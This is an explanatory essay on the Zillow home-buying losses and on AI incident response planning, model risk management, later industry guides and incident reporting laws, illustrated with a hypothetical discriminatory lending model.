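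### Other explanations for the losses

The main difficulty with the first lesson is that people at Zillow may have caused the overpayment by overruling the algorithm. Investors have sued the company for misleading them about the business. In their complaint, which the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check (2026) has published, they allege that managers thought the pricing model was setting offers too low for Zillow to meet its home-buying targets. Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help the company catch up with its competitors, then added "overlays" to the algorithm's prices. Managers raised offers by as much as 7 per cent, according to the summary of the complaint in the court's order in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024). The investors also allege that Zillow told the market it had improved the model when it had decided to override it.

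No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Trial is set for September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. But the allegations are plausible. The $304 million write-down is about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter, and a 7 per cent overlay on a $400,000 home is $28,000. The comparison is rough, because 7 per cent was the alleged maximum and the market was changing too, but overlays of this size could explain a good part of the loss.

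Hall and his co-authors mention that Zillow raised its offers, but in their first lesson they still describe a company that chose to rely on its algorithm. If the investors are right, that description is incomplete, and "keep humans in the loop" is poor advice on its own, because the managers who raised the prices were already in the loop. The third lesson fits the investors' account much better, since reviewers who had no purchase targets to meet could have questioned the overlays as well as the algorithm.

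Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, offered a different explanation in GeekWire. Homeowners know things about their houses that are missing from an algorithm's data, such as a bad smell. They tend to refuse an offer that is too low and accept one that is too high, so a buyer can lose money even if its estimates are right on average. In an invented example, every house is worth $400,000, and the buyer's algorithm offers $420,000 for half of them and $380,000 for the rest, so its average error is zero. If 90 per cent of owners accept the high offer and 30 per cent accept the low one, the buyer overpays for three-quarters of the houses it buys, and its average overpayment across all purchases is $10,000.

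Tests on past sales would miss this, because they measure how well the algorithm predicts prices, not which owners will accept an offer. Etzioni thinks Zillow missed it too, because rising prices hid the errors. If the houses in the example gain 5 per cent before resale, each is worth $20,000 more and the company still makes a gross profit, but it loses money once prices stop rising. Etzioni sat on Zillow's technical advisory board when the company launched, but used no inside information and acknowledged that outsiders could not confirm the theory without Zillow's transaction records.

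This theory gives some support to the first lesson, since an agent who visits a house can notice smells that the algorithm cannot detect. It also suggests comparing the houses Zillow bought with those whose owners rejected its offers, a test the book leaves out. Andrew Knight of RICS, a professional body for surveyors, likewise thinks that Zillow's model may have been accurate overall while sellers steered it towards bad purchases. Knight also draws four lessons, but they only partly match the book's. He agrees about domain experts and constant challenge, and adds that companies should not use a model for a purpose its makers never designed it for. He also warns that people who override an algorithm can introduce their own errors.

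Zillow's explanation was simpler. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected. Zillow also told investors that the business needed too much capital and would make the company's earnings too volatile, as ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported. Zillow has an interest in this version because it is being sued over what it told investors. Still, if the explanation is right, better review might have led Zillow to quit sooner but could not have made the business work.

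All of these causes could have operated together, and one case is not enough to separate them. Nobody can rerun 2021 with Zillow's experts still in place, the way xAI could rerun Grok with a line of its instructions removed. Zillow's competitors would make a useful comparison, because they bought houses in the same market during the same pandemic, but Hall and his co-authors do not make it. They also chose a company that failed, while other companies may have removed their experts, done well, and so never become case studies. The Zillow case does prove that a rich company with good data can lose half a billion dollars this way within months. That is reason enough to ask the book's questions, but not enough to estimate how much any of its remedies would have saved.

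### Whether review depends on people being smarter

In April 2023, Hall and his co-authors supported their first lesson with the remark that AI is "not smarter than humans yet". As a general statement, this is now out of date. AI systems outperform experts at many demanding intellectual tasks, including research mathematics, though they are still unreliable at some tasks people find easy.

A reviewer can be useful without being better than the model, as long as the two make different mistakes. Imagine a model badly overprices 100 of every 1,000 houses, losing $40,000 on each. A reviewer catches 60 of them but also wrongly rejects 90 good purchases that would each have earned $5,000. The reviewer makes more mistakes than the model, but saves $2.4 million and costs $450,000 in lost profit, before wages.

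Human review saves less money if the model improves. If the model overprices only 5 houses in 1,000 and the reviewer catches 3, review saves $120,000 but still costs $450,000. The case for having a person check every decision has therefore weakened for tasks where models have become very accurate. A company could also have a second, separately built model check the first, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

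The book recommends independent oversight of the whole programme through "effective challenge", which means review by experts who did not build the system and have the power to change it. This is partly because people judge their own work too kindly and partly because business leaders have targets to meet. A more accurate algorithm would not have removed either problem at Zillow. If the investors' account is correct, managers who wanted to buy more houses would still have had the same reason to raise its prices.

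## Advice from practice on planning for incidents and reporting them

Independent review prevents only some failures, so Hall and Burt say that every organisation using AI should write and rehearse an AI incident response plan. Burt had advised the head of the FBI's cyber division and was lead author of the bureau's report on the 2014 hacking of Sony. In an article for *Cyber Defense Magazine*, Hall and Burt explain that they wrote such plans for their law firm's clients by combining model risk management from banking with incident response from computer security.

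They thought neither model risk management nor ordinary incident response was enough alone. Model risk management helps prevent failures but does not specifically cover security or what to do during an incident. Ordinary incident response is designed mainly to deal with intruders, but an attack on a model may show up only as unusually heavy use of a service open to customers, and a lending model can discriminate without any attacker.

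BNH.AI published its plan in 2020 as a free set of checklists. Heires (2020), in *For When Artificial Intelligence Goes Awry*, reported that Burt wanted risk managers at the centre of the work because engineers do not know what the legal liabilities are, and risk managers could mediate between them and lawyers.

### The six phases

Hall and Burt borrowed their six phases from computer security. A hypothetical example shows how they work. At launch, a lender's model approved 60 per cent of white applicants and 54 per cent of Black applicants. Six months later, the figures are 58 and 41 per cent, and nobody at the lender has noticed the change. A data supplier has stopped including rent payments, so the model treats many reliable tenants as having no payment history.

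Preparation should have begun before launch. In *Phase I* (2020), BNH.AI recommends defining an incident, agreeing on a severity scale and deciding who will do what. The lender also needs ways for applicants to appeal decisions and for staff to override them, a "kill switch" for the model, and offline backups. It should document how the model normally behaves and what disconnecting it would cost, since both are hard to work out in a crisis.

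The lender then rehearses with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a realistic incident. Hall and his co-authors suggest starter questions in their O'Reilly book, which for this lender would include:

- Who has the authority and the budget to respond?
- Can we take the model offline, who would do it, and what would it cost?
- Which regulators do we have to contact, and who will contact them?
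- Which outside lawyers, insurers or public relations firms will we need?
- Who will speak to customers?

A team may discover, for instance, that only one engineer knows how to turn the model off.

In the identification phase, the lender notices the problem. *Phase II* (2020) lists tests that can help, including disparate impact analysis, which compares a model's outcomes for different groups. Here it would show that Black applicants were 90 per cent as likely as white applicants to get a loan at launch and are now 71 per cent as likely. (US regulators have long used 80 per cent as a rough warning line in hiring cases.) A test for changes in the incoming data would point to the missing rent payments. The team must also decide whether it faces a failure or an attack. If it suspects an insider, it can run employees' own details through the model, presumably to see whether someone has rigged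 it in their own favour.

Containment limits the immediate harm. BNH.AI offers two approaches, "watch and learn" and "disrupt and disconnect", and advises companies to decide in advance when to use each. Watching makes sense if an intruder might reveal their methods, but a lender that watches a discriminating model will wrongly refuse more people every day. Under *Phase III* (2020), the team also traces the data to their source, looks for other systems the model affects, and makes a first assessment of legal liability. It may need to alert the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or a state attorney general. BNH.AI's opening checklist, *Getting Started* (2020), lists credit decisions among the sensitive matters to look for immediately.

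In the eradication phase, the lender removes the cause. *Phase IV* (2020) begins with saving the evidence and recording who has handled it. The lender then shuts the model down or temporarily replaces it with simple rules, human caseworkers or an older model it trusts. BNH.AI recommends testing the replacement for the same problem. This is essential here because an older model would receive the same incomplete data and might refuse the same tenants, whereas a caseworker could ask to see rent receipts.

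Recovery means getting back to normal. The lender restores the rent data, retrains the model if necessary, and checks that it performs as well as it did before the incident. Hall and his co-authors focus mainly on repairing systems in this phase, but the lender should also find the tenants it wrongly refused and reconsider their applications. It might also ask whether the original gap of six percentage points was justified, since returning to normal would restore that gap.

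The last phase is lessons learned. In *Phase VI* (2020), BNH.AI recommends recording what happened, checking earlier legal advice against it, updating the plan and rehearsing the new version. This lender would probably add an alert for missing data.

### What Hall takes from banking

To prevent incidents, Hall draws on SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management that the US Federal Reserve issued after the 2008 financial crisis. He and his co-authors urge readers to study it, as it is only 21 pages long. They also quote its statement that even good modelling and testing cannot eliminate risk, and because some risk remains, they add a response plan.

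Banks that follow the guidance keep an up-to-date inventory of all their models, showing how many people each one affects and who is responsible for it. Developers document each model in a standard template, so a blank section reveals a skipped step and the names on the document show who skipped it. The bank monitors each model until it retires it.

Effective challenge involves two reviews before release, one by technical experts looking for faults in the model and one by auditors checking that the developers followed the rules. Hall and his co-authors warn that companies often judge reviewers by the same criteria as developers, which rewards the reviewers for working fast. A company that cannot afford formal reviews can still hold a weekly meeting to question its designs.

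One executive, often called the chief model risk officer, is accountable for preventing incidents, and their pay may depend on how well the models perform. Hall and his co-authors argue that nobody is accountable for AI incidents if a company considers everyone accountable for them.

All of this also makes an incident easier to handle. In the lending example, monitoring would reveal the fall in approvals, the documents would contain the launch figures for comparison, and the inventory would show who had to act.

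Small firms can rarely afford the whole system. Hall and Burt advise them to start with a response plan, because a company that builds quickly with little review is more likely to have incidents. Suppose, in an invented example, that a small lender has a 10 per cent chance each year of an incident that costs $10,000 a day. A plan lets it stop the harm in 10 days instead of 60. That saves $500,000 per incident, or $50,000 a year on average, so a plan that costs $20,000 a year is well worth having.

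But a plan is not enough on its own. A lender that never compares approval rates will not know it has an incident, however good its plan. BNH.AI's preparation checklist includes an inventory, documentation and monitoring, so even a small firm needs a basic version of each.

### How far the evidence goes

The sum above depends on the plan saving 50 days, but nobody knows the real figure. No published study appears to have measured whether companies with AI incident response plans suffer less harm than those without. Such a study would be difficult because companies that write plans are probably more careful in other ways too.

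Hall and Burt rely instead on professional judgement. In their work they saw up close how companies behave. Some data scientists, for example, would not accept that their systems could discriminate or be hacked. However, Hall and Burt give no figures on how their customers fared, and they sold the kind of service they were recommending, although they gave the checklists away.

They also argue by analogy with computer security and banking. The security analogy works well for practical matters such as who can shut a system down, but less well for discrimination, because a gap in approval rates may need statistical and legal analysis before anyone can say whether it is an incident. Banks have used model risk management for years, but supervisors check that they do it, and most companies that use AI have no such supervisors. Hall and his co-authors call model risk management one of the most "battle-tested"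 frameworks available, but they don't cite a measured reduction in losses.

Some of the advice hardly needs a study to support it. Finding out in advance who can turn off a model takes little effort, and a company that has not done so will lose time when a model has to be turned off. The case for expensive measures, such as separate teams of reviewers, depends much more on evidence that nobody has collected.

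### Later guides

The clearest later use of these ideas is in IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, a 2023 article for privacy professionals. Its authors include Daniel Atherton, the AI Incident Database's editor, but not Hall. The article applies the same six phases and gives the same reasons for treating AI differently from other software. It recommends ten questions about AI risk that BNH.AI, by then renamed Luminos.Law, had published with the Future of Privacy Forum. It also lists common types of failure from the database, so a company can use past incidents to decide what its plan should cover.

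Two security groups published longer guides in 2025. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) includes Tay among its opening examples and counts discriminatory lending as an incident, even though it involves no hacking. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends a model inventory and quarterly tabletop exercises, and it counts biased decisions as a type of incident.

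OWASP's guidance closely resembles BNH.AI's plan, but OWASP probably did not copy it. Its reference list does not include Hall or Burt, and five years after the checklists went online, its contributors reported finding little public guidance. Both guides build on work by NIST and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as Hall and Burt had done. Their agreement therefore suggests that practitioners find this approach usable, but does not independently confirm that it works.

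The IAPP article and the Coalition for Secure AI usefully move stopping or rolling back the system to the containment phase. BNH.AI's checklists leave replacement until eradication unless the company has already chosen to disconnect the system. For the lender, acting earlier would mean fewer wrongful refusals.

Both 2025 guides also cover problems that barely existed in 2020. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to keep the exact prompts and raw outputs for investigators. It also recommends containing an AI agent, which can act through other software, by disabling the agent's tools. Many companies now rent a model from a developer and have no copy to inspect or back up. If the developer's model has been compromised, OWASP advises these companies to limit their connection to it, recheck the outputs they have already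 received and demand an explanation of the cause.

Eradication has become harder too. Hall and his co-authors wrote that an incident should cause no new harm after this phase. Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll warn in *Responding to AI Incidents*, a 2026 slide deck for a law firm's clients, that this may not hold for prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in text that a language model reads. Fixing the weakness behind one attack does not necessarily prevent the next. They still recommend tabletop exercises, partly to decide how to handle problems nobody has seen before.

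### Reporting incidents to others

In their 2020 O'Reilly article, Burt and Hall also asked organisations to report AI incidents publicly "where feasible", so that others could protect themselves. They admitted that legal liability and other barriers might make this difficult. The same conflict appears in their firm's checklists, where *Phase III* includes AI incident databases among the places to inform "if necessary or appropriate" and, a few lines later, a reminder about legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. A cautious lawyer will usually advise silence, and McGregor noted in 2026 that companies had mostly kept their records private.

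Other industries have had more success with incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and rail. It finds that few systems both teach lessons and hold companies accountable, so a government that wants both may need separate systems.

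Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. It may also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari that found identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. That is better evidence than anyone has for response plans, but it concerns a legal duty and a different kind of harm. The wording of these laws affects what companies report. Where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

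Voluntary reporting systems can collect near misses, which are far more common than serious accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI is similar, most of the useful lessons are in companies' own files, and a public database built on news stories will miss them.

Aviation's confidential reporting system works partly because NASA runs it and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish people. US railways copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of 800 companies took part. Confidentiality is not enough if an industry does not want to cooperate. Wei and Heim think AI developers may also be hard to persuade, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

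Fear of liability recurs across these industries. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though people do not always act as they say they will in surveys. Companies that expect lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records, which would undermine Hall's advice on documentation. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their comparison is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one.

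Legal duties to report AI incidents are still narrow in late 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, originally from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. The EU has since postponed its obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The reporting duty is in a different part of the Act from the postponed rules, but it depends on their definition of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical force before then. Draft EU guidance lists discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable incident, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A separate duty already applies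 to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In the United States, Wei and Heim found no federal reporting duty specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state, and federal rules cover autonomous vehicles. All 50 states also have laws on reporting data breaches, which may apply if an AI system leaks personal information. None of these American rules would require the lender in the example to report that its model had discriminated.
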